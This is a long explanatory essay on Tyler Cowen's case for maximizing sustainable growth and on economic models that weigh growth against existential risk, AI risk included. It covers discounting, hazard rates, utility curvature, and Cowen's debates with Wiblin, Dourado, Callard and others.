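# Maximizing Sustainable Growth and the Risk of AI Catastrophe: Tyler Cowen's Argument and the Economic Models of Growth and Existential Risk

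## Terms and arithmetic the argument rests on

Economic growth is the rise over time in what a society produces and consumes per person. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argues that the best thing a society can do for its future is to grow as fast as it can sustain. He sets two limits on this pursuit, human rights and the survival of civilization.

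What should a society that shares Cowen's view do about a technology, such as artificial intelligence (AI), that may both speed growth and end civilization? Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent. Even that would be a large change, since income per person in the United States has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, observes that the world in which AI transforms living standards is also the one in which it seems most likely to pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

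Charles I. Jones is a growth economist at Stanford who wrote several of the main models of growth and existential risk. He has been on leave since 30 June 2026 to work as a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic, according to 冷眸 (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of one of his later articles. His papers on existential risk predate the move.

Economists have modelled the choice between growth and safety since 2016. Their models and Cowen's argument use much of the same arithmetic.

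### Compound growth

Each year's growth comes on top of all the growth before it. An income of $10,000 reaches about $27,000 after a century if it grows 1 percent a year, and about $72,000 if it grows 2 percent. This difference of one percentage point, which few people would notice in any single year, makes one society 2.7 times as rich as the other after a century and more than seven times as rich after two. The number of years income takes to double is roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in percent, which gives 70 years at 1 percent, 35 at 2 percent and 7 at 10 percent.

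In an essay for Cato Unbound (2019), Cowen writes that if the United States had grown one percentage point less per year between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had Mexico's standard of living. Growing one percentage point less per year for 120 years leaves a country with about 30 percent of the income it would otherwise have had. He also notes that two extra points of annual growth triple income, relative to what it would have been, in 55.5 years.

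These examples all involve a rate gain, a lasting rise in the speed at which income grows. A level gain is a one-off rise in income that leaves the growth rate unchanged. Suppose a country grows at 2 percent a year. A reform that immediately makes it 10 percent richer leaves it 10 percent above its original path in every later year. A reform that raises growth to 2.1 percent has almost no visible effect at first, but it matches the one-off reform after about a century and puts income about 22 percent above the original path after two, and the gap keeps widening. Much of the force of Cowen's argument depends on whether policies and technologies deliver rate gains, which is an empirical question.

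### Discounting well-being and discounting money

Gains a century from now matter to today's decisions only if the people who will enjoy them count. Discounting well-being means counting it for less merely because it lies in the future. Even a low rate has drastic effects over long periods. At 2 percent a year, one death today outweighs nearly 20,000 deaths 500 years from now. Cowen rejects such discounting, though he does not insist on a rate of exactly zero in all circumstances. His argument requires only that the chance of a much better and sustainable future has decisive weight in present choices. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, reports broad agreement among moral philosophers that the rate should be zero, but suspects they agree because they overlook agent-relative reasons, the reasons people have because of their own particular ties to others.

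The reasons for discounting money are different. A dollar today can earn interest, so at 5 percent a year, someone who wants to provide $100 in a century needs to set aside only 76 cents now. People in the future will also probably be richer, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Neither reason implies that future people matter less. Cowen accepts discounting financial flows in many settings, including company decisions. It is consistent to discount a bridge's future revenue at 4 percent and a future life at zero.

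Uncertainty is another reason for a positive discount rate, and this one does apply to well-being. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends discounting future utility to allow for outcomes that lie outside the decision-maker's model and could upset the plan. This kind of discount reflects doubt about whether the future well-being will exist, and it seems compatible with counting that well-being in full if it does. The size of the discount should depend on the chance that civilization ends first.

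### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate stays at 0.1 percent a year, civilization has a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, about a 50 percent chance of surviving 700 years, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. On average, it lasts 1,000 years.

With a constant hazard δ, Jones writes the chance of surviving T years as e^(−δT). If the hazard changes over time, the sum of the yearly hazards replaces δT. Cumulative risk, the chance that the catastrophe ever happens, depends on the sum of the hazard over all future time. If that sum is infinite, eventual catastrophe is certain, so civilization has a positive chance of lasting forever only if the hazard falls fast enough to keep the sum finite.

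The hazard can fall towards zero and still not fall fast enough to leave any chance of lasting forever. If it starts at 0.1 percent and shrinks by 1 percent of its current level each year, the yearly risks add up to 0.1, and the chance of lasting forever is about 90 percent. If it instead falls to half its starting level after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three, and so on, it also approaches zero, but the yearly risks add up without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Even then, the chance of survival would take about 100,000 years to drop to one half.

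A constant hazard has the same effect on a calculation as a discount rate. Someone who discounts well-being at 2 percent a year treats the future as if civilization had a 2 percent chance of ending every year, which would give it about 50 years left on average. In the welfare sum in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the effective discount rate is the individual death rate plus the yearly extinction risk, minus the birth rate, and none of these terms involves a preference for the present.

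A temporary reduction in hazard has a lasting effect, much as growth does. If an annual hazard of 0.1 percent is halved for one century and then returns to its old level, the chance that civilization survives to any later date is about 5 percent higher, in relative terms, than it would have been.

### Curvature of utility

Comparing extra income with extra safety requires estimating how much good the extra income does. Economists do this with a utility function, which assigns a level of well-being to each level of consumption. The curvature of the function, gamma, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by half if gamma is 1 and by three quarters if gamma is 2.

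Jones and many others use the utility function u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where c is consumption. When γ equals 1, this becomes u(c) = ū + log c, with the natural logarithm, and is called logarithmic utility. The constant ū reflects the value of being alive at all. Jones sets the utility of death to zero, and when γ is above 1 the consumption term is negative, so without a positive ū, life would have lower utility than death.

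The table shows the utility a person gains when their consumption rises from today's level to some multiple of it. One unit equals a year of today's consumption, with every dollar valued at what the last dollar is worth to the person spending it.

| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Utility gain, gamma = 1 | Utility gain, gamma = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
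| 50 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.00 |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. For any gamma above 1, utility has a ceiling that no level of consumption can exceed. With gamma at 2, the first doubling provides half of the total possible gain from higher consumption.

Gamma also describes attitudes to gambles, which is why Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call it relative risk aversion. If tails on a coin toss would permanently halve a person's consumption, someone with logarithmic utility accepts the bet when heads would at least double it. Someone whose gamma is 2 refuses however large the prize, because halving consumption would lower utility by as much as unlimited consumption would raise it.

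Curvature also affects the discount rate on money. Under the standard Ramsey formula, which Mogensen explains, the discount rate on consumption equals the discount rate on well-being plus gamma times the growth rate. If the rate on well-being is zero and consumption grows at 2 percent a year, the rate on consumption is 2 percent with logarithmic utility (gamma at 1) and 4 percent with gamma at 2. At those rates, $100 of consumption a century from now is worth about $14 and about $2 today, respectively.

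### The value of life in consumption units

A model that weighs consumption against survival needs a dollar value for life. Economists infer one from the small risks that people take or pay to avoid. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one expected life, so economists put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US agencies routinely use figures of that size or larger in safety policy. At $10 million, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $86,000, according to Stanford GSB 2026). Applying a value inferred from tiny risks to large ones is a strong assumption, since most people could not raise $100,000 at short notice.

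In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones converts this into a value per year. A 40-year-old might live another 40 years, so $10 million comes to $250,000 a year. He puts U.S. consumption per person at around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. It can be worth more than that consumption because of curvature. The calculation values everything at the worth of the last dollar spent, which is low, while the first dollars, which buy food and shelter, are worth far more.

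The figure of 6 is uncertain. In the 2025 paper, Jones puts consumption per person at $56,000 in 2023 and values a remaining life at about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 per year of life when spread over 40 years. A ratio of 6 would require a value of a statistical life of about $13.4 million. But dividing by 40 treats a distant year of one's own life as equal to the present one, and if people discount their later years by 1 percent a year, the ratio rises to about 5.4. Something between 4.5 and 6 seems reasonable. A lower figure gives survival less weight against extra consumption, and so favours taking risks.

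The value of life also changes as people get richer, and gamma determines how fast. If it is 6 today, doubling consumption raises it to 6.7 with logarithmic utility and to 13 with a gamma of 2. A tenfold rise in consumption raises it to 8.3 and 69, respectively.

### The social planner

Most of the models assume a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses the best policy for everyone. For each future year, the planner multiplies the number of people by the utility each of them gets and by the chance that civilization has survived until then. The planner may also discount future well-being. The planner then adds up all the years and picks the policy with the highest total. Cowen's view of the future corresponds to a discount rate at or near zero.

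Jones points out that, with a sum of this kind, the planner in his model treats the death of 10 percent of the population in each period as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction, because each person faces the same chance of dying either way. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and he grants that a model reflecting that feeling could imply more caution.

No such planner exists. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that Jones does not specify who would carry out the safety spending he recommends, and suggests that a natural extension would be to have national governments do it, each acting for its own citizens. Governments and companies also have rivals, unlike a lone planner.

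Cowen would probably not accept the planner's total as the measure of a good future. In Cato Unbound he describes himself as a pluralist, not a utilitarian, and he treats human rights as a constraint on policy. He concedes that past a certain level of comfort a utilitarian has only modest reasons to want more wealth, which is roughly the position of a planner whose gamma is 2. But he thinks a pluralist still has strong reasons, because a richer society also brings more creativity, more discovery and kinder relations at work, and these have value beyond the happiness they produce.

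## 1984 to 2018: the case for maximizing sustainable growth

Cowen wrote *Stubborn Attachments* partly as a response to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asked whether consequentialism, the view that people should judge acts by their consequences, can give coherent advice. In an appendix, he argued that the social discount rate, the rate at which public decisions reduce the weight of future costs and benefits, should be zero. Parfit did not discuss economic growth there. In his Cato Unbound essay, Cowen describes his book as an attempt to work out the appendix's implications.

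Parfit (1981) had first applied the argument to energy policy, and he developed it in *Energy policy and the further future* (1983). He argued that distance in time does not matter morally in itself, although it often accompanies things that do, such as lower probability, interest on money and greater wealth, and that each of these should be dealt with directly. An uncertain harm should count for less because it is uncertain, whether it would come next year or in two centuries, but a uniform discount rate also gives less weight to harms that are certain. Cowen and Parfit then jointly made the case against discounting in *Against the social discount rate* (1992).

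Cowen worked on the book for about 20 years. He added to Parfit's premise an account of what a society that cares this much about the future should do.

### Comparing societies instead of people

Almost every policy makes some people better off and others worse off, so few are what economists call Pareto improvements, changes that help somebody and harm nobody. Judging any other policy requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss, and many economists doubt that anyone can do this objectively. Kenneth Arrow deepened this doubt with his impossibility theorem, which proved that no procedure can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent ranking for society while meeting a few modest conditions.

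Cowen looks for a case in which the weighing is easy. Life in Denmark today is better for virtually everyone than it was in 1930, and most people would also judge life in Denmark better than life in Burkina Faso. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), an episode of his podcast Conversations with Tyler, he adds that where people choose to migrate supports such judgments, and that a society with three to five times the living standard of another is simply better. He then reasons that if the much richer society is better, so are the choices that lead to it.

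A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Cowen assumes the agreement that Arrow showed to be unavailable. The objection seems half right. Arrow's theorem causes trouble when people rank the options in conflicting ways, and hardly anyone would choose the Denmark of 1930. But people disagree a great deal about smaller differences, such as how much income a forest is worth, and actual policies mostly make small differences at first. Cowen therefore needs a reason to think that small policy differences grow into large differences between societies.

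Cowen also needs the comparison to hold between societies made up of different people, which raises Parfit's nonidentity problem. Suppose a society buries nuclear waste that will kill millions of people several generations later. The decision also changes who meets whom and when they conceive children, so the victims would never have been born without it, and it is hard to say whom it harmed. Cowen answers that the society without the waste enjoys far more good in total, whoever its members are. He admits that this makes his view "oddly collectivist" for a defender of individual liberty.

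### The Crusonia plant

Compound growth links small choices now to large differences later. Cowen illustrates it with the Crusonia plant, an imaginary plant devised by the Chicago economist Frank Knight. *A Human Rights Case for Economic Growth*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, traces the plant to self-renewing trees in *Robinson Crusoe*. It reseeds itself and keeps growing forever without anyone's labour, so anyone who cares about the future would value it above almost any crop that yields a fixed harvest.

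Cowen says the nearest thing in the real world is a well-functioning modern economy. It keeps growing because people have new ideas, most ideas survive, and good institutions let later generations build on them. South Korea was about as poor as much of sub-Saharan Africa in the early 1960s. Cowen also points to evidence that prosperity persists over very long periods, including a paper suggesting that how well a region was doing in the year 500 helps predict how well it is doing today.

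The plant's value depends on not discounting future well-being. Cowen thinks distance in time should matter no more than distance in space. He asks his readers to imagine astronauts who travel at nearly the speed of light, age very little, and return in the far future. He thinks it would be absurd to take less care of them because their ship is faster.

Mogensen replies to this analogy with an argument from partiality. Most people reject the idea that a stranger matters less for being far away, yet they think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, wherever each lives. If a generation has similar ties to its contemporaries and immediate descendants, it may favour them without believing that later lives are less valuable. Cowen can accept a little partiality, but not enough to outweigh a far better future.

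### Wealth Plus, rights and the rule

Cowen wants to maximize Wealth Plus, a broader measure than gross domestic product (GDP) that also counts the value of leisure, household production, and environmental amenities. He thinks GDP already reflects many of the other things people care about, since a healthier population, for example, is also more productive. His Principle of Growth is to maximize the sustainable growth rate of Wealth Plus and, when in doubt, to choose growth.

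Human rights limit the principle. Cowen calls them "nearly absolute", where "nearly" allows exceptions in minor cases in which respecting a right would have extremely bad consequences. Like the philosopher Robert Nozick, he treats rights as constraints on what people may do to others, but he does not list them. He told Wiblin that the rights in the book are a placeholder, resting on the intuition that some acts, such as torturing babies, are wrong even if they would raise long-run growth. He also leaves open whether people have a right to be helped when others could save them. Such a right, if broad, could require large transfers to the poor, so much of the theory's practical content depends on the answer.

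Within these limits, he wants societies to treat growth as a rule rather than reconsider it case by case. Each departure does enormous harm to the distant future, he says, so people do better if they resolve never to depart from the rule. Wiblin asked why this requires a rule, since if growth mattered so much, judging each act by its consequences would lead to the same verdict. Cowen largely conceded the point. The rule may still be useful because the harm from one exception is so hard to see. A policy that lowers growth by a hundredth of a percentage point seems harmless, but a hundred such policies lower it by a full point.

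This reasoning explains why Cowen is unenthusiastic about redistribution. Peter Singer argued in a 1972 essay that people in rich countries should give away most of what they have, because a child dying far away matters as much as one drowning in a nearby pond. Cowen extends the same impartiality to people in the future. In a passage quoted in *Stubborn Detachment* (2019), a critical review in Current Affairs, he says that our strongest obligations are to sustainable growth and the spread of civilization, and that these will eventually help the poor more than massive charitable redistribution would. He does support transfers that raise growth, such as programmes against malnutrition, and thinks nearly everyone should give more than they do.

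### Acting without foresight

People who care about the far future face an old objection to consequentialism, that nobody can foresee the consequences of an act. A driver who stops at a yellow light delays the drivers behind, which changes when they get home and when they conceive children. Within a few generations the world contains different people, perhaps including another Hitler. If every act changes history in this way, it is hard to see how anyone could know which acts are best.

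The philosopher James Lenman pressed the objection with a story about D-Day. The Allies must choose between two beaches. One is probably much better for the war, but nobody can tell which, and landing at one of them will break a dog's leg. Lenman thinks the dog's injury gives the commanders at best an extremely weak reason to prefer the other beach, because the unknown stakes are so much larger. If all choices are like this, nobody can be guided by foreseeable consequences.

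Cowen answered him in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006). He suggests that Lenman's story is persuasive because of how people make rough comparisons. Someone who considers Mozart and Beethoven about equally great would not change their mind if one more short piano piece by Beethoven were found, but would if fifty new symphonies as good as his Fifth were found. Similarly, uncertainty about the distant future can outweigh a dog's broken leg without outweighing something much larger. If one landing would kill a hundred civilians and the other none, the commanders should clearly choose the second. Everyone would also stop a terrorist from detonating a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, even though doing so reshuffles the future as thoroughly as any other act.

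He adds that people are rarely as ignorant as Lenman's commanders. Suppose the Allies know that one beach would be better if there were a windstorm, and that a windstorm is very unlikely. With nothing else to go on, they should choose that beach. Cowen concludes that uncertainty is a reason to concentrate on large goals, a position he calls "big event consequentialism", and to be modest about the means. He compares the details of a political view to a bet on a slightly crooked roulette wheel, where the favoured number is the best choice but will still usually lose.

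*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post named after Lenman's article, goes further and argues that unknowable stakes do not undermine ordinary judgments of expected value at all, in which case even the dog counts. Cowen's more cautious answer is enough for his purpose if growth resembles his examples. The lives in Manhattan and on the beach are visible, near-term benefits that count whatever happens afterwards, but most of the benefit of growth lies in the distant future, which nobody can foresee. Cowen would say that good institutions and norms are beneficial across a wide range of possible futures, so nobody needs to know which one will arrive. The case for growth then depends on the historical claim that improvements tend to last.

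### Whether the gains last

Cowen says the weakest point of his book is that progress may revert to the mean, as many ancient Greeks believed it did, so that each improvement eventually disappears. In that case, he writes, advice about the long run would amount to rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

Cowen does not claim to refute the pessimists. He told Wiblin that even if history has, say, a 37 percent chance of going backwards, the 63 percent chance of progress still dominates the expected value, because so much more is at stake if progress continues. A sacrifice that would return a hundredfold in a world of lasting progress still returns 63-fold on average. He also thinks pessimism may be partly self-fulfilling.

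The answer is weaker once the calculation includes the odds that a policy succeeds. In the Cato Unbound essay, Cowen imagines that the best available idea for maximizing growth has a 2 percent chance of being right. Multiplying this by his figure for the chance that the gains last gives about a 1.3 percent chance of both, which reduces the hundredfold return to an expected return of about 1.3 times. Cowen meant both numbers as illustrations, and a policy can help without being the best possible one. But the advantage of growth is no longer so large that the calculation doesn't need checking.

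The economist Noah Smith raises a related difficulty in a review on his blog, Noahpinion. In the standard models, many policies described as pro-growth, such as cutting the top tax rate from 40 to 25 percent, raise the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. Models of the kind Paul Romer developed are the exception. In these, a richer economy does more research, finds more ideas and so becomes richer still, which means that anything that raises income today has enormous effects in the long run. Smith doubts that history works this way. He suspects that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain and the Netherlands for reasons other than slightly higher incomes that could support a few more researchers.

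He asks what an official in Ming China in the 1400s should have advised to bring about industrialization. Even with centuries of hindsight the answer is unclear, and countries that deliberately built factories and dug coal often had disappointing results. Smith concludes that ignorance about what produces lasting growth acts as a kind of discount rate, giving the present generation a reason not to sacrifice too much for a future that its efforts might not improve. Cowen similarly thinks economists know much more about which policies damage growth than about which ones raise it. Anyone who accepts this has a strong reason to avoid wrecking a working economy, but a much weaker reason to make costly investments in speeding up its growth.

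The economist Robin Hanson (2018), a colleague of Cowen's, agrees with the book's main claims but finds its arguments for them weak. He observes that many people see the growth of recent centuries as a temporary departure from the normal course of history. He adds that future technologies could make populations grow much faster, in which case the economy might grow without individuals getting richer. The second point matters for Cowen's argument, which begins from the judgment that life in a richer society is better for nearly everyone in it.

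### Whether more wealth still improves lives

Well-being may not keep rising with income. In surveys, people in some poor countries report being about as satisfied as people in much richer ones. Cowen replies that the two groups often use words like "satisfied" differently. Kenyans have told pollsters that they are fairly happy with their health care, which he attributes to lower expectations rather than good care. Within any one country, richer people are clearly happier than poorer ones. Surveys also leave out everyone who has died because they lacked a medicine that a richer society would have invented.

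In a response to Cowen's Cato Unbound essay *The Case for the Longer Term*, Joshua Kim of Dartmouth College accepts that growth is good but asks why it should come before everything else. He points out that even with growth of less than 2 percent, US GDP per person will rise from about $60,000 to about $90,000 by 2050. He would gladly give up some of that increase for better community colleges and a $15 minimum wage. Cowen answers that good investments in education also raise growth, so the conflict is smaller than Kim supposes, and that richer countries help poorer ones by buying their exports and passing on technology.

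Neither reply covers the case in which helping today's poor does slow growth. There Cowen relies on his pluralism. Yet he told Wiblin that he does not expect life ever to become a hundred times better than it is today. He guessed that people could make it twice as good and quite a bit longer, though he doubted that anyone could measure this. If the value of a life can only double, the good that income does levels off even as income compounds, much as it does for someone whose gamma is above 1. Faster growth would then bring the good life sooner, but that benefit would not keep multiplying.

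Cowen admits that he has no reply to the objection about animals. Wealth Plus measures benefits to human beings. Growth has meant less habitat for wild animals and factory farming for billions of others, and he accepts that it may not be good for the animal kingdom as a whole. He rightly notes that other philosophers have not worked out how to weigh animals against people either, but he gives someone who puts substantial weight on animals no reason to think that growth makes the world better overall.

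### What the argument asks people to do

Several reviewers complain that Cowen's central terms are too loose. The Cato Institute's reviewer finds that he leaves "sustainability" largely undefined, though it covers both environmental amenities and whatever a durable civilization requires. Hanson makes the same complaint about rights and about Wealth Plus, which can be stretched to include any good thing that critics say growth harms. This looseness also weakens Cowen's argument, because if Wealth Plus includes everything people value, the claim that societies should maximize it is close to a truism. The interesting claim is then that ordinary economic growth is a good guide to Wealth Plus.

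The philosopher Agnes Callard, another respondent, thinks Cowen starts from radical premises and ends up at the status quo. He gives all future people equal weight, then recommends hard work, loyalty to friends and respect for existing institutions. On her reading, Cowen advises leaving things roughly as they are because nobody can know how to help people a thousand years from now.

Cowen replied that he wants governments to spend much less on the elderly and much more on the young, a position neither major US party supports. Callard answered that his argument for this is the weakest part of the book. Cowen reasons that a new life partly makes up for the value lost when another ends, so the cost of replacing a person should affect how much to spend on saving one. Callard holds that one human being cannot replace another. Asked how she would set a health budget, she proposed asking how much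 care a society owes each person, just as she owes each student comments on an outline but not on a full draft. Cowen thinks any such decision involves trade-offs between lives, whether or not people admit it.

A later result gives Cowen another way to defend the policy. Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, shows that under standard assumptions, caring more about the future means caring less about the elderly. Suppose the market interest rate is 4 percent, so that 21 cents saved at age 30 grows to a dollar by age 70, and people plan their saving so that the two are worth the same to them. A government that discounts consumption at only 2 percent values a dollar for a 30-year-old 40 years from now at 45 cents today. If it respects people's saving plans, it must value a dollar for a 70-year-old in that same future year, who is 30 today, at 21 cents,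 less than half as much. This argument does not require anyone to be replaceable, but it concerns consumption and does not settle how much to spend on saving lives.

Hanson tests whether people really care about the future by asking whether they will accept policies that require sacrifices now. He proposes abolishing taxes on bequests, cutting protection for old firms, giving members of Congress 20-year terms, electing presidents for life, and letting people sell themselves into slavery. He would also end the legal limits on trusts that reinvest nearly all their returns. Because investments can earn more than the economy grows, such trusts could come to own most of the world's assets and would drive down interest rates, which would make the future matter more to every investor. Cowen replied on Twitter that he already supported much of the list, though not presidents for life, and that he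 wanted readers to think about principles broader than particular policies. Some of Hanson's proposals would violate almost anyone's idea of rights, so which policies Cowen's argument permits depends heavily on which rights it protects, and Cowen did not list them.

Smith draws a narrower conclusion from the book, which he reads as a manifesto for basic research and green technology. More knowledge gives humanity more options, and so a better chance of finding whatever sustains growth over the very long run. Green technology makes growth less likely to destroy its own foundations. Smith thinks there is a small chance that industrialization will eventually make the planet uninhabitable, in which case humanity would have done better to remain subsistence farmers for many thousands of years. His case for research is weaker than his case for green technology. More options rarely hurt a single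 sensible decision-maker, but new knowledge also gives more options to people who would use it destructively.

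## 2018 to 2020: how the argument handles the risk of collapse

Cowen wants to maximize the rate of sustainable growth, meaning growth that does not undermine the civilization or environment that produces it. Growth that made the planet uninhabitable would not qualify. In his Cato Unbound essay he lists environmental protection among the public goods that a growth-maximizing government must supply, since civilization cannot last without it. In the book, Cowen asks how to raise the growth rate, how to make civilization more stable, and how to deal with environmental problems. In *Book notes*, on an early version of the text, a reader remarks that libertarians tend to ask the first question, conservatives the second and the left the third.

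The word "sustainable" clearly excludes a policy that is certain to wreck civilization, but it is less helpful with a technology that makes everyone richer and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. Cowen told Rob Wiblin, in the Conversations with Tyler episode, that earlier drafts of the book contained a great deal on existential risk and that it took him years to cut it. He had not changed his mind about any of it. But the judge Richard Posner had published one of the first books on the subject, writers in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) had followed, and Cowen decided that growth was the idea people still underrated. He also thinks that fear is bad politics, because voters who hear too much about a catastrophe respond by denying it.

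The book therefore makes an exception for collapse but gives little guidance on applying it. Cowen has discussed how to apply it mostly in interviews and in one exchange of essays.

### Whether growth and stability conflict

Wiblin was research director of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. He asked Cowen why anyone should concentrate on making the future richer sooner instead of making sure there is a future. Cowen answered that the two goals usually go together. A society that stays poor gets conquered, probably by nasty people, and many past societies collapsed because they were too poor to withstand drought or failing harvests. He expects that if the United States stopped growing, many free countries would fall or become unfree, and debt would crowd out spending on things like protection against asteroids.

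Wiblin replied that this shows only that a country needs enough growth, and that going from 4 to 8 percent a year might not make anything more stable. Cowen pointed out that the United States was growing at only 2.7 percent during a strong recovery with a large fiscal stimulus, so it was far from growing fast enough to endanger itself. That is a reasonable answer for the United States in 2018, but it would not apply to an economy growing at 10 percent.

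The Soviet Union, a harder case, industrialized very quickly under Stalin in the 1930s and had nuclear weapons by 1949. Cowen considers this growth obviously good on balance because it enabled the Soviets to stop the Nazis. Wiblin agreed that it looks good in hindsight, but said that someone watching the nuclear standoff begin might well have wished the country had stayed poorer. Cowen replied that nobody understands nuclear stability very well, and that the only country to use nuclear weapons did so when no other country had them. He added that the theorists who expected another nuclear war soon after 1945 may have been right about the odds, and the world may just have been lucky. If so, Soviet growth helped to win one war but brought a large risk of a worse one, which weakens the claim that growth and stability go together.

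Wiblin's deeper worry was that technology is improving faster than the wisdom and institutions needed to control it. Cowen thinks institutions are improving faster than technology. When the world economy grows by more than 4 percent in a year, he attributes perhaps one percentage point to new technology and most of the rest to better management and incentives, especially in China and India. But better-run factories in India do little to control new weapons, so this evidence does not really address Wiblin's worry.

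Cowen thinks safety work is worthwhile. He calls nuclear weapons "always the number one issue" and recommends that people work on reducing the risk. But he doesn't know what most people could usefully do about it, whereas almost anyone can do something for growth.

### The odds of collapse and the hobbit society

Cowen said there was an extremely small chance that neither humans nor a successor species would exist in 100 years. He put the chance at 10 percent or more over 1,000 years, but he had in mind a collapse into a much poorer world ruled by violent bands, not human extinction. He estimated the risk of nuclear war at below 1 percent a year, and the chance that two countries would exchange single nuclear weapons within 30 years at about 5 percent.

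Cowen expects the yearly risk of extinction to rise over the next century. He worries most that existing destructive power will become cheap and portable. He once asked friends to imagine that anyone could destroy a city by willing it for five minutes, and to guess how long it would be before someone did. He does not know the answer but thinks nobody should be optimistic.

Cowen considered an extreme version of stopping growth in response to these worries. Suppose people thought the world was 70 percent likely to end, say through nuclear weapons, unless humanity adopted a "hobbit society", a simple life like that of Tolkien's hobbits. Cowen still would not try to create one. He argues that nobody knows how to do it, that the attempt would require brutal totalitarian rule, and that it might bring the nuclear war forward. He compares it to braking so hard that the car goes off a cliff. He would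 rather make the dangerous technology safer, for example through better warning systems and a more secure second-strike capability, meaning weapons that can survive a first attack and so remove the pressure to launch early.

The hobbit example is about feasibility. Cowen doesn't deny that a permanent hobbit society might be better than a short industrial one if people could choose it freely. He rejects world government, since even the European Union struggles to hold together, and he worries that mass surveillance would corrupt the rulers who control it. But there are many measures between abolishing industry and leaving technology alone. Cowen praises the international cooperation that dealt with loose nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed, and the hobbit example gives no reason to think that similar restrictions on other technologies would fail.

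Cowen conceded that growth maximization no longer decides what to do if civilization is likely to end quite soon, because there is then no long run in which growth can compound. In that case, he said, people must fall back on "brute deontology", rules about which acts are right and wrong whatever their consequences. The concession makes sense for a disaster that nobody can prevent. If people can prevent it, Cowen's premises give them a strong reason to do so, because the whole future depends on it. Wiblin suggested that a high risk might also be easier to reduce than a low one, and Cowen agreed.

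### Dourado's gamble

In a response essay for Cato Unbound, the economist Eli Dourado asked Cowen to imagine an action with a 50 percent chance of instantly tripling the world's wealth and a 50 percent chance of destroying civilization. Dourado expected Cowen to reject it, even though it raises wealth by half on average. But a society that judged every gamble by its worst outcome, a rule known as minimax, could hardly grow at all. Cowen must therefore want society to be somewhat averse to risk, and Dourado asked how much.

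Dourado suggested that society could either apply minimax to gambles that might annihilate civilization and judge all others by their average outcome, or build risk aversion into the measure of Wealth Plus, as economists do with utility functions. Under the second approach, someone would have to choose how much risk aversion to include. He also wondered whether the answer should depend on how common civilizations are in the universe. Cowen ties sustainability to how irreplaceable civilization is, and losing one civilization is less of a disaster if there are many others.

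The first answer is unworkable if taken literally, because nearly every important decision has some tiny chance of contributing to the end of civilization. The second is enough to reject Dourado's gamble without treating extinction as special. With logarithmic utility and a year of life worth six times a year's consumption, tripling everyone's income raises the value of a year from 6 to about 7.1. A 50 percent chance of 7.1 is worth about 3.5, far less than a certain 6. An ordinary planner would reject any version of the gamble with more than about a 15 percent chance of destruction.

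In *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility*, Cowen answered that good institutions promote both growth and stability, so improving them avoids the conflict in most cases that matter in practice. He accepted that real conflicts would remain and that his book offers no solution to them. He does not believe in maximizing the expected value of civilization and places "special weight on the costs of extinction". He would refuse a double-or-nothing bet on the whole galaxy, even with a 51 percent chance of doubling it. He added that his arguments apply best to futures not too far from current growth trajectories.

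The galaxy bet differs from Dourado's because a second galaxy could mean twice as many lives, each as good as the present ones. In that case, the falling value of extra income gives no reason to refuse. Someone who simply adds up lives should accept, since the expected total rises by 2 percent, and should keep accepting, even though after ten rounds the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840. Cowen's refusal shows that he departs from simple addition, but the departure could be small. At those odds, the bet is a bad one for anyone who counts the loss for just over 4 percent more than an equal gain. His answer to a bet with a 90 percent chance of doubling the galaxy would show much more about his special weight, but he didn't discuss one.

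### A horizon neither too short nor too long

Cowen relies on a particular view of how long civilization will last. In *Tyler Cowen*, a 2020 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled arguing in a Stanford lecture that the time horizon must be neither too short nor too long. If it is too short, the benefits of compounding never arrive, and if it is too long, so much is at stake that people stop caring about growth and "just care about safety". In the lecture he had guessed, half jokingly, that humanity has another 700 or 800 years.

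He made the same point to Eric Weinstein, saying that virtually any good theory of politics needs some notion of the apocalypse, according to The Portal Wiki's transcript of episode 16. At the Foresight Institute, he acknowledged that existential risk far outweighs growth on extremely long timescales, and said his argument works best for people who think on shorter ones.

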